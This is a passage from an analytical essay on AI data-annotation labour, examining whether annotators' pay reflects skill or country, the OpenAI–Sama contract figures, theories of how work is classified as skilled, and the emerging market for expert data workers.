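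Evidence for a single system comes mainly from the vendors. The research group SOMO found that 20 of the 30 vendors it examined, all suppliers to large technology companies, had their headquarters in the United States, though many recruit worldwide. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) identified 17 companies that do annotation or content moderation on the continent, 11 of which also ran centres elsewhere, mostly in the Americas. A vendor with offices on two continents can compare costs and move work between them. Kirn Gill, who rates search results for Telus in Missouri, expected to lose his job when the state's minimum wage rose from $13.75 to $15.

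Wallerstein's theory can treat all of this as one system with peripheries inside its core countries. It can also explain why the Chinese state matters, since strong states are central to his account of the core. China allows only approved companies to offer generative AI to the public, and the first eight, including Baidu and ByteDance, got a head start. But if any badly paid, competitive work counts as peripheral, no finding about where annotators live could contradict the theory. The theory alone also doesn't explain why a peripheral job in Missouri pays ten times as much as one in Nairobi.

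Current evidence suggests that the United States and China are two centres with largely separate data and rules, but that they draw on some of the same poor workers. How separate they are depends on the share of labelling that Chinese companies order from abroad, which nobody has published. If it is only a few per cent, inland-sourcing is still the normal Chinese arrangement. A share of a third or more would suggest that the double wall protects only sensitive data and that Chinese companies otherwise buy labour much as American companies do.

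Prices would be a better test than maps. If Kenyan vendors halved their price for labelling video, prices in Guizhou and Missouri would soon fall too in a single market, but would hardly change in separate ones. Researchers would need several years of contract prices for the same task in each place, and vendors keep those secret. Changes in local costs would be easier to study. A Chinese base that opened in 2018 on the usual terms would lose its rent subsidy around 2026. If its work then moved to Kenya, cost would have mattered more than the barriers around the Chinese market. If the work moved to another Chinese province with a fresh subsidy, the case for a separate Chinese hierarchy would be stronger.

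## Does pay follow skill or country?

The American data workers who answered the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey earned about ten times as much an hour as the Kenyans who labelled text for OpenAI. But the two groups did different jobs for different clients, so living in Kenya may explain only part of the difference. To measure that part, researchers have to compare the pay of people in different countries who do the same task equally well.

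Annotation vendors keep their pay data secret, so the best evidence comes from freelancing platforms, which log the worker, client and price of each job. On these platforms, country has a large effect on pay even among people with similar records, although part of this effect reflects skills that people tend to learn in particular places.

### Splitting a pay gap

Average pay depends on the kind of work as well as on where people do it. According to Casilli and colleagues, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, reported in 2021 that freelancers on online platforms earned an average of $7.60 an hour and data workers $3.30. These figures are now mostly of historical interest because they predate the demand for experts that chatbots created. They also don't show whether data work pays less everywhere or whether data workers are more likely to live in poor countries.

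Suppose annotators in two countries divide their time between simple and hard tasks, and do both equally well.

| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay for simple tasks | $10 | $5 |
| Hourly pay for hard tasks | $30 | $15 |
| Share of hours spent on hard tasks | 75% | 25% |
| Average hourly pay | $25 | $7.50 |

The gap in average pay is $17.50 an hour. If annotators in the poor country kept their own mix of tasks but earned the rich country's rates, they would average $15 an hour, which is $10 less than the rich country's average of $25. The difference in tasks therefore accounts for $10 of the gap, and location accounts for the remaining $7.50.

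The split changes if the calculation uses these annotators' own rates. At those rates, but with the rich country's mix of tasks, they would average $12.50, so tasks would account for only $5 of the gap and location for $12.50. Ratios avoid this problem in this example. Annotators in the rich country earn 3.33 times as much, which is a factor of 1.67 for tasks multiplied by a factor of 2 for location, regardless of which is calculated first. This is one reason economists usually work with percentages or logarithms instead of dollars.

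Workers in different countries also differ in experience, ratings and much else. Researchers use regression to estimate how much each of these affects pay, and attribute any remaining pay gap between countries to location. This can overstate the effect of location if clients notice something the data leave out, such as better written English.

The estimated effect of location can also be too small. If clients give hard tasks mainly to people in rich countries, part of the pay gap that the calculation attributes to the work is due to location. Ratings raise the same problem, because workers need a first job to get a rating, and Agrawal and colleagues found that clients seldom hired newcomers from poorer countries. Able workers who never get the chance to do hard tasks will look unskilled in the data.

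### Different pay from the same client

*The International Price of Remote Work* (Brinatti, Cravino and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to showing whether pay follows skill or country. It uses the profiles of about 100,000 workers on one of the largest freelancing platforms, collected in January 2019 and November 2020, and the job histories of about 30,000 of them. The work ranged from data entry to law. Indians on the platform earned about a third as much as Americans.

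The researchers then took account of occupation, experience, test scores, success rates and other details on workers' profiles. The worker's country accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in pay, more than all the other factors in the model put together. The client's country accounted for 0.04 per cent. The 31 per cent is a share of all the differences in pay on the platform, including those between two Americans, not a share of the gap between an American and an Indian.

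Pay rose with income per head in the worker's country, with an elasticity of 0.22. This means that a worker in a country with ten times the income per head of another earned about 66 per cent more than a similar worker in the poorer country. Among workers with the same client, the elasticity was 0.15, a difference of about 41 per cent. Online work therefore seems to greatly narrow the pay gap between countries without closing it.

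Workers in richer countries might still be more skilled in ways that a profile doesn't show. Brinatti and colleagues tested this with exchange rates. When a currency falls against the dollar, local jobs pay less in dollars but freelancers are as skilled as before, so their dollar pay should stay the same if it depends only on skill. When a currency fell by 10 per cent, freelancers' dollar pay fell by about 2 per cent. This elasticity of 0.20 is close to the 0.22 in the comparison between countries, which suggests that most of the country gap reflects what people could earn locally rather than hidden differences in skill.

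The test assumes that a falling currency does not also make people less productive. This assumption is doubtful in a crisis like Venezuela's, where power cuts came with the inflation, but more convincing for ordinary movements in exchange rates. The same pattern appears inside the United States, where freelancers in richer states ask for higher pay, even though the states share a currency and mostly a language.

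Emmanuel and mainstream economists both expected pay to follow local wages, so this evidence supports both and does not settle why local wages are low. It also supports part of Graham and Anwar's argument about a planetary labour market. When competitors' pay fell by 10 per cent, a worker's pay fell by about 7 per cent, wherever the competitors lived. The occupations that clients sent abroad most often had smaller pay differences between countries.

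### When a skill belongs to a place

Some people doubt that location explains the remaining gap. Ozimek (2023), in *U.S. Remote Workers in a Global Economy*, examined about 2 million hourly contracts on Upwork from 2020 and 2021. The same client paid American freelancers 82 per cent more than others, on average, after he allowed for the category of work, whether the freelancer had experience and whether Upwork had given them a top rating. Clients outside the United States and Canada paid Americans 61 per cent more, so favouritism by American clients doesn't explain the whole premium.

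Ozimek sees American freelancers' pay premium mainly as a reward for skill. The premium was largest in sales and marketing, where it helps to know American customers, and smallest in technical fields such as engineering. He also argues that clients would avoid Americans if they merely charged too much, but American clients were 51 per cent more likely to hire them than similar freelancers from other countries who asked for the same rate.

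This second argument is weaker than it looks, because clients who trusted Americans more without good reason would behave the same way. The hiring advantage almost disappeared among clients outside the United States. His controls for quality are also cruder than those of Brinatti and colleagues. But his point about marketing is good, since some knowledge is easier to acquire in one country than in another.

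*The global polarisation of remote work* (Braesemann, Stephany and colleagues, 2022), which covers 1.8 million jobs on one platform between 2013 and 2020, has the clearest examples of this. The best-paid occupation was paralegal work, which required knowledge of the client's legal system, often the American one, but not exceptional formal education. People who recorded audio adverts also earned a lot if they had an American accent. A Kenyan could learn either skill, though an American may have it just from growing up in the United States.

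Average pay on this platform was over $30 an hour in the United States, Britain and Russia, and about $6 in Bangladesh and the Philippines. Braesemann and colleagues built a model that included education, income per head, internet access and the size of the technology sector, and it explained 44 per cent of the differences in average pay between countries. These factors describe countries, not individual freelancers, and income per head is itself part of what makes location matter, so the 44 per cent does not measure the share due to skill.

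Braesemann's team also found that pay varied more between occupations than between countries. Clerical work and jobs based on talking to people averaged $6 to $9 an hour, compared with $16 to $17 for computing. Brinatti and colleagues found that country mattered more than anything else they measured, but they held occupation constant and looked at individual contracts, while Braesemann's team compared the averages for occupations with the averages for countries. Brinatti's approach comes closer to comparing the pay of two people doing the same task.

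### Workers who never get hired

Comparisons of pay leave out the applicants whom clients rejected. *Geographical Discrimination in Digital Labor Platforms* (Galperin and Greppi, 2017) uses data from March 2012 to December 2015 on both winning and losing bids at Nubelo, a Spanish-language platform where most workers lived in Spain or Latin America. Its main sample has 46,799 bids for 2,500 jobs posted by employers in Spain. The bidders for each job competed for the same task, and nearly all of them shared the employer's language, so communication problems are unlikely to explain the results.

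The average bid had a 5.3 per cent chance of winning. A foreign bidder's chance was 2.2 percentage points lower than that of a similar Spaniard who asked for the same price, a penalty of about 42 per cent. The penalty was 3 percentage points when the researchers controlled only for price. It barely changed when they added controls for work experience and a completed profile, and fell mainly when they added feedback from earlier clients.

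Employers also paid more to hire people from their own country. When they chose a Spaniard, the foreign bids they turned down were on average 14 per cent lower. The foreign discount was about 12 per cent for jobs that attracted only newcomers and 8 per cent for jobs that attracted only experienced workers. It was 16 per cent among bidders with poor feedback and 5 per cent among those with good feedback. How much workers had written about themselves on their profiles made little difference.

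Galperin and Greppi conclude that employers judged workers' quality by nationality when they lacked better information, a form of statistical discrimination that Agrawal and colleagues had proposed. The hiring results support this fairly well, but the pay results are weaker. The differences in pay results between newcomers and experienced workers, and between workers with good and poor feedback, are small compared with their margins of error. A sizeable hiring penalty also remained after every control, so better information might not eliminate it. A later study, *Unmasking Hiring Bias* (2025), also reports a strong advantage for American freelancers, even when their profiles matched others' in skills and pay.

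The 16 per cent premium on Nubelo is much smaller than the 82 per cent premium on Upwork. One reason is that Spain is only about twice as rich as Argentina, where the largest group of foreign workers lived, while Upwork's workers come from a much wider range of countries. The Nubelo figure also excludes the jobs that foreigners won, perhaps often because they charged much less.

Some data workers hide where they live. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for AI training platforms. One seller with a Kenyan phone number advertised accounts based in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. The account's owner and the worker split the pay. If workers can earn more this way even after giving up a share, location must have a large effect on earnings. But the buyers may be paying for access to tasks that aren't offered in their own country, rather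 than for a higher rate on the same task.

One platform worker interviewed for *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025) said that clients who learned he was from the "Third World" decided he deserved less and paid people elsewhere more for the same task. His account cannot show how common this is, but it fits the hiring studies.

### Advertised rates in December 2026

Pay for training AI systems now ranges from $12 to more than $200 an hour, according to Mercor's *AI Trainer Salaries*. The company lists location among the reasons pay varies, along with experience, specialism and platform.

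*The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, covers 3,988 roles that were open on 4 December 2026 with a stated hourly rate. The gap between platforms was widest in legal, medical and financial work, where the median advertised rate was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $12 at Welo Data. The job board attributes part of this gap to the two companies hiring in different countries.

When the job board counted only roles open to US residents, the gap was still 12.5-fold, down from 25-fold, with Surge AI at $300 and Volga Partners at $24. An American could apply for either, so most of the difference must come from something other than country. One company may want senior doctors and the other bookkeepers, or they may screen for different credentials. The way roles are grouped also matters, since in separate comparisons by field the highest medians were $180 for medicine, $141 for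 law and $180 for finance, all well below Surge AI's $300.

The fall from 25 to 12.5 happens because Volga Partners' $24 replaces Welo Data's $12 as the lowest rate in the comparison. The two companies may be buying different work, so the fall doesn't show that country doubles pay. Country may also affect the American figures indirectly, since a role open to Americans can also be open to people in cheaper countries, which may hold down the rate.

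Legal, medical and financial work is also an extreme case. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one among roles open to US residents, and 3.8 times as much among all roles. If differences between countries explained most of the variation between platforms, the gap should have been much wider when the rest of the world was included. The two figures don't cover exactly the same kinds of work, but they suggest that the choice of platform can matter a lot even for people who live in the same place. These are advertised rates, which don't show who got the jobs or how many hours they were paid for.

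### Research teams that pay by location

Some academic papers show more clearly how location affects pay, because researchers publish what they paid and why. For *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) had nine annotators, three each for India, Kenya and Nigeria, label YouTube comments from their own country. Each annotator labelled 3,200 comments under the same guidelines, deciding whether each comment referred to gender and, if so, whether it was positive, negative or neutral. The team paid them at an institution's standard rates for short-term consultants, which depended on country and level.

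| | India | Kenya | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per day | about $4.40 | $10.47–$13.92 | about $8.60 |
| Annotators' ages | 20–29 | 20–39 | 30–49 |
| Background | Two postgraduate students and an undergraduate | Graduates, in fields such as engineering and law | Computer science, business, medicine |
| Agreement between annotators (1 is perfect) | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

The best-paid Kenyan earned more than three times as much per day as the Indians. Seniority may explain some of this, since the Indian annotators were young and all three were still studying. But it cannot easily explain why the Nigerians, who were the oldest, earned less than the Kenyans. Pay did not rise with agreement between annotators either, since the Indians agreed with one another most and earned least. Agreement is an imperfect measure of quality here, though, because many of the Nigerian comments were ambiguous.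 Still, the employer in the paper explicitly based its pay scale on country for the same kind of task.

The project also differed from ordinary outsourcing in that the team wanted people who knew each country's slang and social norms, so an Indian worker could not replace a Nigerian one. Because the three groups did not compete with each other, there was little pressure for their pay to converge.

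*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) paid three groups to check questions for testing AI tutors. Six undergraduates at technical universities earned $5 an hour to check whether the science was sound. Three doctoral students earned $15 an hour to judge whether each question tested the intended risk to learning, and 24 workers on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific earned $10 an hour for a simplified version of that job.

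Comparing the undergraduates' $5 with the crowd workers' $10 cannot separate the effect of location from that of qualifications or the task. Hazra and colleagues do not name the undergraduates' country and write only that $5 was above the minimum wage everywhere they recruited these students. The crowd workers already had degrees, which could justify some of the difference. Their rate followed Prolific's guidelines on fair pay, so the two rates came from different standards of fairness, one local and one set by the platform.

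Using the local minimum wage as a standard can produce very different rates. *CrossNews-UA* (2025), a dataset for comparing news stories, based its pay on Ukraine's minimum wage of $1.12 an hour. Workers rated the project 4.98 out of 5 for pay, task design and the organisers' responsiveness. *From Variance to Invariance* (2026) paid four students about €18.30 an hour to label narratives in documents, over €6 more than the minimum wage in their country. The tasks were different, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of location. But both teams could call their pay fair by comparing it with local wages, and following this standard means paying people in different countries different amounts for equal work.

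### From OpenAI's $12.50 to take-home pay

OpenAI's contract with Sama is one of the few for which both the client's price and the workers' pay are public. Perrigo reported the figures for TIME in January 2023. OpenAI wanted labelled examples of violent, hateful and sexually abusive text to train software to detect such material. It agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour.

Most of the annotators had a basic salary of about $170 a month. They also received a monthly bonus of about $70 because the text was disturbing, and could earn more by meeting targets for speed and accuracy. After tax, this came to between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, or 11 to 12 per cent of what OpenAI paid. The quality analysts who checked their labels could take home up to $2 an hour. Sama disputed these figures and told TIME that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid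 the most. The higher figure is 30 per cent of what OpenAI paid.

The $12.50 also had to cover tax and Sama's other costs, but the cost of checking labels can explain only part of the difference. Even if every annotator had had their own quality analyst earning $2 an hour, the pair's combined take-home pay would have been $3.44 an hour, just over a quarter of the price.

On these figures, there was room to pay more. An extra dollar an hour would have raised an annotator's pay by about 70 per cent. If Sama had passed the whole cost on to OpenAI, the price would have risen by only 8 per cent. A client might leave over an increase of that size, but the small rise weakens the argument that better wages must drive the work away, at least for a contract like this one.

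The margin does not prove that Sama made a large profit, because nobody outside the company knows its other costs. It also doesn't show how much of the low pay was due to the annotators living in Kenya. An American vendor would also charge more than it paid its annotators, so measuring the effect of location would require that vendor's price and wages for labelling the same passages equally well.

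As a rough comparison, the median wage in the American survey was $15 an hour, more than the hourly rate OpenAI paid Sama to cover wages and everything else. A vendor paying that wage would have lost money at Sama's price. OpenAI therefore probably received part of the saving from lower Kenyan wages as a lower price, as Emmanuel would expect. One would need Sama's accounts for the project to know whether it kept another part as profit, or whether competition left it with almost none, as Wallerstein would expect.

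## Is data work unskilled?

Muzammil Hussain of the Indian vendor Tika Data said annotators are paid little because the job is low-skilled. Casilli and colleagues write that clients and platforms insist on the "unskilled – thus, undeserving – nature of tasks". Many of the people who do these tasks have degrees, and some are engineers, but this doesn't prove that the work is skilled, because people can be more qualified than their job requires.

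### Three meanings of skill

A worker's abilities are what that person can do, such as write software, read an X-ray or follow Nairobi slang, and they stay with the worker from job to job. A job's demands are the abilities anyone would need to do it well enough. A job's classification is what employers, unions and governments agree to call it, and it often determines which pay scale applies.

A data worker's skill, the skill the job requires and the job's official classification can all differ. A Venezuelan engineer who solves captchas has far more skill than the job requires. A job can also require more skill than its classification suggests, for instance if an employer calls it "basic labelling" but sends back the work of anyone who can't handle unusual cases. Surveys of workers' education measure the skill workers have, and wage scales tend to reflect classification. Few studies measure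 the skill the tasks require, although most of the dispute is about that.

### How work comes to be called unskilled

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the American writer and former metalworker Harry Braverman described how managers reduce the skill that jobs require. They study how a craftsman works, take over the planning, divide the rest into small steps and hire cheaper workers for each step. Data work is often organised this way, with clients writing the rules and annotators applying them. By this argument, many data jobs do require little skill, because they were designed that way.

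Braverman also distrusted official classifications. The United States census had come to class machine operators as semi-skilled and most labourers without machines as unskilled, so a lorry driver ranked above someone who drove a team of horses. Braverman saw no reason to think that driving a lorry was harder to learn. As people left farms for factories, the statistics showed a more skilled workforce whether or not the new jobs required more skill.

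Phillips and Taylor (1980), in *Sex and skill*, went further and argued that classification often depends on the sex and bargaining power of the workers. In one of their examples, women made paper boxes on hand-fed machines, and employers classed the work as unskilled. Carton-making was more automated and took less concentration, but both men and women did it, and employers classed it as semi-skilled. Phillips and Taylor offered their article as a set of questions rather than a finished position. Steinberg, in *Social Construction of Skill*, later extended the criticism to the scoring systems that employers use to rank jobs.

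Economists who study human capital, meaning the education and training that make people more productive, argue instead that pay depends on what an ability is worth to employers and how many people have it. Reading takes years to learn, but it earns no premium where nearly everyone can read. Outlining pedestrians could likewise take care and still pay badly because millions of people can do it. These economists would also doubt that misclassification could last. If the women making boxes were worth more to employers than they earned, a rival firm could hire them for slightly more and still profit.

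This reply holds only if rival employers compete for workers. It also takes scarcity as given, but institutions often create it. Unions have limited apprenticeships, professions limit licences, and annotation platforms close some tasks to whole countries. The clearest evidence for Phillips and Taylor would be two tasks that pay differently because employers call one of them skilled, even though both are equally hard to learn, equally valuable to the client, and open to equally many capable and willing people.

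### Graduates on simple tasks

Between 2018 and 2023, Casilli and colleagues surveyed and interviewed data workers in four countries.

| | Evidence | Where the workers came from | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 283 questionnaires, 19 interviews | Microworkers and Clickworker | Over half had degrees, often in engineering or computing |
| Brazil | 477 questionnaires, 15 interviews | Microworkers; online groups for the interviews | As many had degrees as had only finished secondary school |
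| Madagascar | 296 questionnaires, 147 interviews with workers and managers | Ten companies | Three quarters had higher education |
| France | 909 questionnaires, 90 interviews | Foule Factory | Two in five had degrees |

The figures cover users of particular platforms and employees of particular firms, so they can't establish the share of graduates among all data workers. A long questionnaire may also attract people who are comfortable with written tasks. But Casilli's team found large numbers of graduates in four very different economies, both on platforms and in offices, so the pattern is unlikely to come from one unusual sample.

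In Madagascar, nine in ten employees were under 35, and few were promoted. French clients kept tight control of the work and left few middle-management posts for local staff. Employees did often move sideways, for example from annotation to content moderation. About half their pay was a bonus tied to performance targets. The companies had recruited educated people but gave them little chance to use more of their education.

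*The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* adds Argentina and more detail on education and earnings. It uses the same Brazilian survey and draws on the same research programme in Venezuela, so it is not independent confirmation.

| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 220 | 477 | 214 |
| University degree | 41% | 43% | 63% |
| Secondary school or less | 31% | 44% | 15% |
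| Did over 20 data tasks a month | 19% | 11% | 51% |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | $83 | $112 | $70 |
| Women | 30% | 64% | 36% |

For comparison, an earlier ILO survey of data workers around the world found that 57 per cent had degrees.

The Venezuelans were the best educated of the three groups and did the most tasks, but earned the least. These averages are rough, since a few people earned a lot and many earned almost nothing. Venezuelans were also known for accepting the lowest-paid tasks. Still, if clients had been paying for education, the Venezuelans should have earned the most. The study concludes that the tasks rarely used these workers' training. It describes a kind of "virtual brain drain", in which engineers and scientists stay in the country but spend their time on low-paid tasks for foreign clients. It also cites Rani and Furrer, who called data work an inefficient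 use of human capital, especially in poorer countries where educated people are scarce.

A graduate doing a simple job is evidence of wasted education. Le Monde diplomatique's *KI-proletarene i Kamerun* (2026) describes a similar case. Boris, a student in Yaoundé, the Cameroonian capital, spends his evenings in an internet café marking pedestrians, cars and road signs for Remotasks, and makes around 500 CFA francs, or 76 euro cents, in four hours. His studies make that wage more striking, but they don't show that the work takes skill.

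The Venezuelans did use their education to get and keep the work. They researched clients to find out what they wanted, wrote bits of code and keyboard shortcuts to work faster, ran instructions through translation software and learned to convert digital currency. Solving captchas for a dollar per thousand doesn't require programming, but workers may need to program to make a living from it. In an office, technical staff, trainers and a payroll department would normally handle such things. Platform workers do them unpaid, which is a good argument for higher pay even where the task is trivial.

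The surveys also allow a rough test of Phillips and Taylor's argument about sex. Women did most of the data work in the Brazilian and French samples, but men made up about two thirds of the sample in Venezuela and over two thirds in Madagascar, and the work had no better standing there. Sex can't be the main reason clients call annotation unskilled, though it may affect who gets the better tasks. Weak bargaining power fits all four countries better, since the workers were dispersed, easy to replace or outside the lead firm.

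### Judgement that nobody counts

From June to August 2022, Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) observed two Indian annotation centres for the study *Making Data Work Count*. The centres were in smaller cities and towns and employed young local graduates. Clients and managers counted nearly everything, including tasks, hours, quality and individual performance. The researchers call the belief behind this "total countability". Clients had the most say over what to count, and the counts left annotators little room for the discretion they needed in unclear cases.

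Such counting could make a job look simpler than it is. Suppose an annotator spends five minutes deciding whether a man pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist, then asks the client. The record shows only one label from a slow worker. As at Sama, the client's answer becomes a rule, and the next annotator applies it in a second. The first annotator's judgement is now part of instructions that belong to the client. This resembles the separation of planning from doing that Braverman described, except that here the annotator did some of the planning.

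Clients' accuracy targets can reward good judgement when a case has a known answer, but raising a question nobody had thought of does not improve an annotator's score. Discretion alone is a weak test of skill, because almost every job involves some. The Indian study shows that the work is less mechanical than the counts suggest, but it does not measure how long the necessary judgement takes to learn.

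The time and money a task takes are also an unreliable guide to how much skill it needs. *Discipline and Label* (2024) contrasts annotation's reputation as unskilled work with the time and money that accurate annotation takes. But a task can be slow simply because there is a lot to do. An annotator may spend an hour patiently tracing every railing in a street photograph and learn nothing new after the first ten minutes.

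### Checking an AI agent's work

Some recent annotation is much more demanding. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, describe a test that the chipmaker NVIDIA built for AI agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. An agent might have to make a spreadsheet, write a report about it and put the chart into a presentation. The test has 305 such tasks, with an average of nine subgoals each. Annotators went through recordings of agents attempting them, averaging 55 steps per recording, and answered four questions about every step:

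- Which subgoal was the agent working towards?
- Was that subgoal possible on this computer?
- Did the step bring it closer?
- Did the step complete it?

A single task took an annotator between 5 and 20 hours. The rules were strict and sometimes subtle. For instance, checking one's work usually didn't count as progress, but it did if the check showed that the previous approach was wrong. At first, reviewers only commented on the annotators' labels, but the recordings were so long that they struggled to give thorough feedback. The team then had each reviewer label the whole recording independently before seeing the annotator's version. If the two sets of labels differed on more than 5 per cent of steps, the annotator had to redo the work.

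The 25 annotators and reviewers came mostly from India (56 per cent) and Nigeria (24 per cent), and the rest from Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. The vendor required a bachelor's degree and at least six months' experience of annotating computer-use agents. Recruits also had to pass tests of English, the Linux operating system and the labelling procedure. Those with coding experience went into a "technical" pool and the others into a "non-technical" one. The "non-technical" label described the tasks better than the people, since 40 per cent of that pool had engineering degrees and another 27 per cent had master's degrees in science.

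Annotators and reviewers agreed closely even before they discussed their answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.99 on which subgoal a step was for, 0.94 on completion, 0.87 on progress and 0.85 on whether the subgoal was possible. Wang and colleagues then tried to replace them with AI models. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, nearly matched people at identifying the subgoal, scoring 97.0 out of 100 against their 98.4. It did much worse than people on progress (74.7 against 94.1) and on whether the subgoal was possible (61.9 against 91.6). The researchers suspect that these two questions are more subjective, and people also agreed on them somewhat less.

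A menu option that seems to be missing may be inside a submenu that the agent hasn't opened. If new code adds a feature but also a bug, a judge could reasonably count the step as progress or not. Deciding such cases consistently takes some understanding of how software behaves, so the job probably demands more than care and patience. This doesn't show that the job demands a degree, because all the recruits had one, so there is no comparison with people who didn't, and they took their Linux test only after compulsory training. Weak performance by AI is also an imperfect guide to human skill, since some tasks that are hard for software are easy for people. Newer models may also do better.

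### Who can label a scan

Annotating medical images often involves work that doctors don't usually do, which complicates what seems the easiest case for calling annotation skilled. Doctors train for years to read these images. But *Small Labels in Big Data* (Hu, 2022), based on ten months at two Chinese medical AI start-ups, reports that radiologists normally interpret a scan and write a report, while machine learning often needs the exact edge of every lesion traced. Doctors can disagree about where the edges are, and tracing them on thousands of images takes a great deal of time.

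Hu describes a new occupation in China, the "medical annotation specialist", and sees it as a sign that medical expertise is spreading beyond the people who usually hold it. The occupation shows that what counts as expert work can be negotiable. The job requires recognising a lesion and drawing round it accurately. Senior doctors are trained mainly in recognition, and someone who has traced ten thousand lesions may be better at the drawing.

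Data work with a simple interface can still be difficult. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) describes how 17 specialist radiologists from four countries checked labels that a language model had extracted from X-ray reports. They looked at each X-ray and chose "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree". Each case went to three radiologists, who judged it without seeing one another's answers, on a platform running in what the paper calls "crowd sourcing" mode. The procedure resembled work on Mechanical Turk, but the radiologists needed specialist knowledge to choose an answer.

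Employers pay more for medical knowledge. Hannah Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, advertised for interns with a medical background to label medical data in Beijing at 500 yuan ($70) a day. At the advertised four days a week, that comes to about 8,700 yuan a month, nearly six times the base pay at the labelling centres in Guizhou. Guizhou's workers also got bonuses and lived somewhere much cheaper, so the gap doesn't measure the value of medical training alone. But human-capital theory would predict higher pay for medical labelling, because anyone can learn to outline a car fairly quickly, while far fewer people can recognise a tumour.

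### A case for recognition

*From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) argues that annotation should be recognised as skilled labour. Many Latin American women take it up because they have relatives to care for and few other ways to earn. Mushro compares their work to housework, which other people also depend on but hardly notice. Platforms reserve valuable tasks, such as mapping objects in three dimensions, for people with credentials or company connections, which leaves most women in easily replaceable roles.

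Mushro's evidence is a survey of 30 annotators found through platforms, messaging groups and personal recommendations between May and August 2025. Women made up 68.8 per cent of respondents, which isn't possible if all 30 answered. The figure would fit 11 out of 16, so many respondents may have skipped the question. Several women reported no discrimination at work. Mushro is affiliated with Sapien AI, a vendor that could benefit if clients saw its workforce as more skilled.

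Dependence on data work doesn't show that the work is skilled, because a task can be both essential and easy. Mushro also distinguishes "higher-skill" annotation from the rest, which implies that some annotation takes less skill. The point about access is stronger. If a woman could learn 3D mapping in a month but never gets the chance, we can't infer much about her ability from the fact that she does the lowest-paid tasks.

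Mushro reports that audio recordings by people in Spain can pay over three times as much as recordings by Latin Americans, which is close to the comparison needed for Phillips and Taylor's argument. Speaking one's native Spanish is equally easy in Madrid and Caracas, so the higher rate isn't a reward for greater skill or more demanding work. Mushro attributes it to customers who prefer European Spanish. Spain may also have fewer people willing to record themselves for a few dollars, and some buyers may need the accent for products they sell there.

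### Sorting the tasks

Hussain is right about what captchas, simple image tags and selfies demand of workers. People can learn these tasks in hours at most, and the degrees some workers hold are a sign of poor job markets. Classifying this work as more skilled would be misleading, though workers could still have a claim to better pay for other reasons, such as unpaid waiting or the client's market power.

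At the other extreme, reading X-rays demands rare knowledge, and both the sociologists and the economists can explain why it pays more. Judging comments in local slang is harder to classify. An outsider might need years to learn what a Kenyan insult implies, but millions of Kenyans already know. The work takes skill, but it can still be low-paid because that skill is common where the workers live.

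The argument over classification matters most for the large group of tasks that are neither clearly skilled nor clearly unskilled, such as labelling detailed street scenes, tracing lesions that someone has already identified, and checking the work of AI agents step by step. These tasks have long instructions, unusual cases and high accuracy targets. Vendors train people for days or months to do them, but long training doesn't prove that the work is difficult, since some of it may cover the vendor's software or office rules.

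A better measure of skill would be how long beginners take to reach the client's required accuracy, and how many never reach it. Researchers would give the same instructions to school leavers, graduates in unrelated fields and specialists, then test them at intervals on new examples, including rare ones. Suppose 90 of 100 school leavers could label street scenes with 98 per cent accuracy after two days, but only 30 could judge an agent's progress reliably after a month. The second task would clearly require more skill. If graduates were no better than school leavers at judging progress, the vendor's degree requirement would not select for the skill the task needs.

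*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) used part of this design. In two sessions, 51 Hungarian school pupils aged 15 to 18, none with medical training, did medical annotation. About half began with AI help and half without it, and the standard was an independent radiologist's judgement. Two sessions are too few to follow how people learn, and a fuller test would need graduates and doctors doing the same work. Researchers would also have to record who left and why, because a task would look easier than it was if weaker annotators gave up. In the Hungarian study, 17 of the 68 recruits missed a session because of illness or timetable clashes. Measuring performance with and without AI help is also useful, because software that draws the first outline changes what the person has to know.

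Besides learning time, human-capital economists would want to know how many people could pass the test and would accept the wage. Vendors already have much of this information in their training records, entry tests and applicant lists. If two tasks took equally long to learn and attracted equally many capable applicants, but the one called "expert" paid five times as much, the client would have to show that the data labels from that task were worth five times as much. Otherwise, the higher pay would be due more to the task's name than to the work involved.

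## Who is hired as an expert

AI companies increasingly buy data from lawyers, doctors, engineers and other professionals. Vendors in this expert data market, such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Handshake AI and micro1, recruit people for their credentials and sell their work to AI companies. The highest advertised pay is $400 an hour. Applicants have to pass a series of checks, some of which depend as much on where they live as on what they know.

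### Why AI companies pay professionals

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a report in The Verge and New York Magazine that 凤凰网 also published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). By early 2025, many people in the industry feared that progress would stall. Training on sample answers and human ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but weren't reliable enough for much real work.

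Software engineering was an exception because a computer can run code and check whether it works, so a model can try many versions and learn from the ones that pass. There is no automatic test of whether a financial analysis or a page of advertising copy is good. To create such tests, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write lists of criteria for good work in their fields, which the industry calls rubrics.

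Several other tasks have developed around rubrics. Some people write an ideal answer that meets every criterion, or explain each step they took to reach it so that a model can learn from the reasoning. Others write "stumpers", requests that the current model fails. Stumpers are hard to write because a model's failures are hard to predict. It may solve advanced physics problems but tell a passenger to change between two railway lines that don't connect.

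The most elaborate projects simulate a whole workplace. Mercor puts lawyers, bankers or consultants into teams with their own email, calendars and chat. They produce a hundred or more documents about an invented business decision, such as whether a fictional mining company should move into data centres. A second team then uses the documents to set tasks that a model can't complete.

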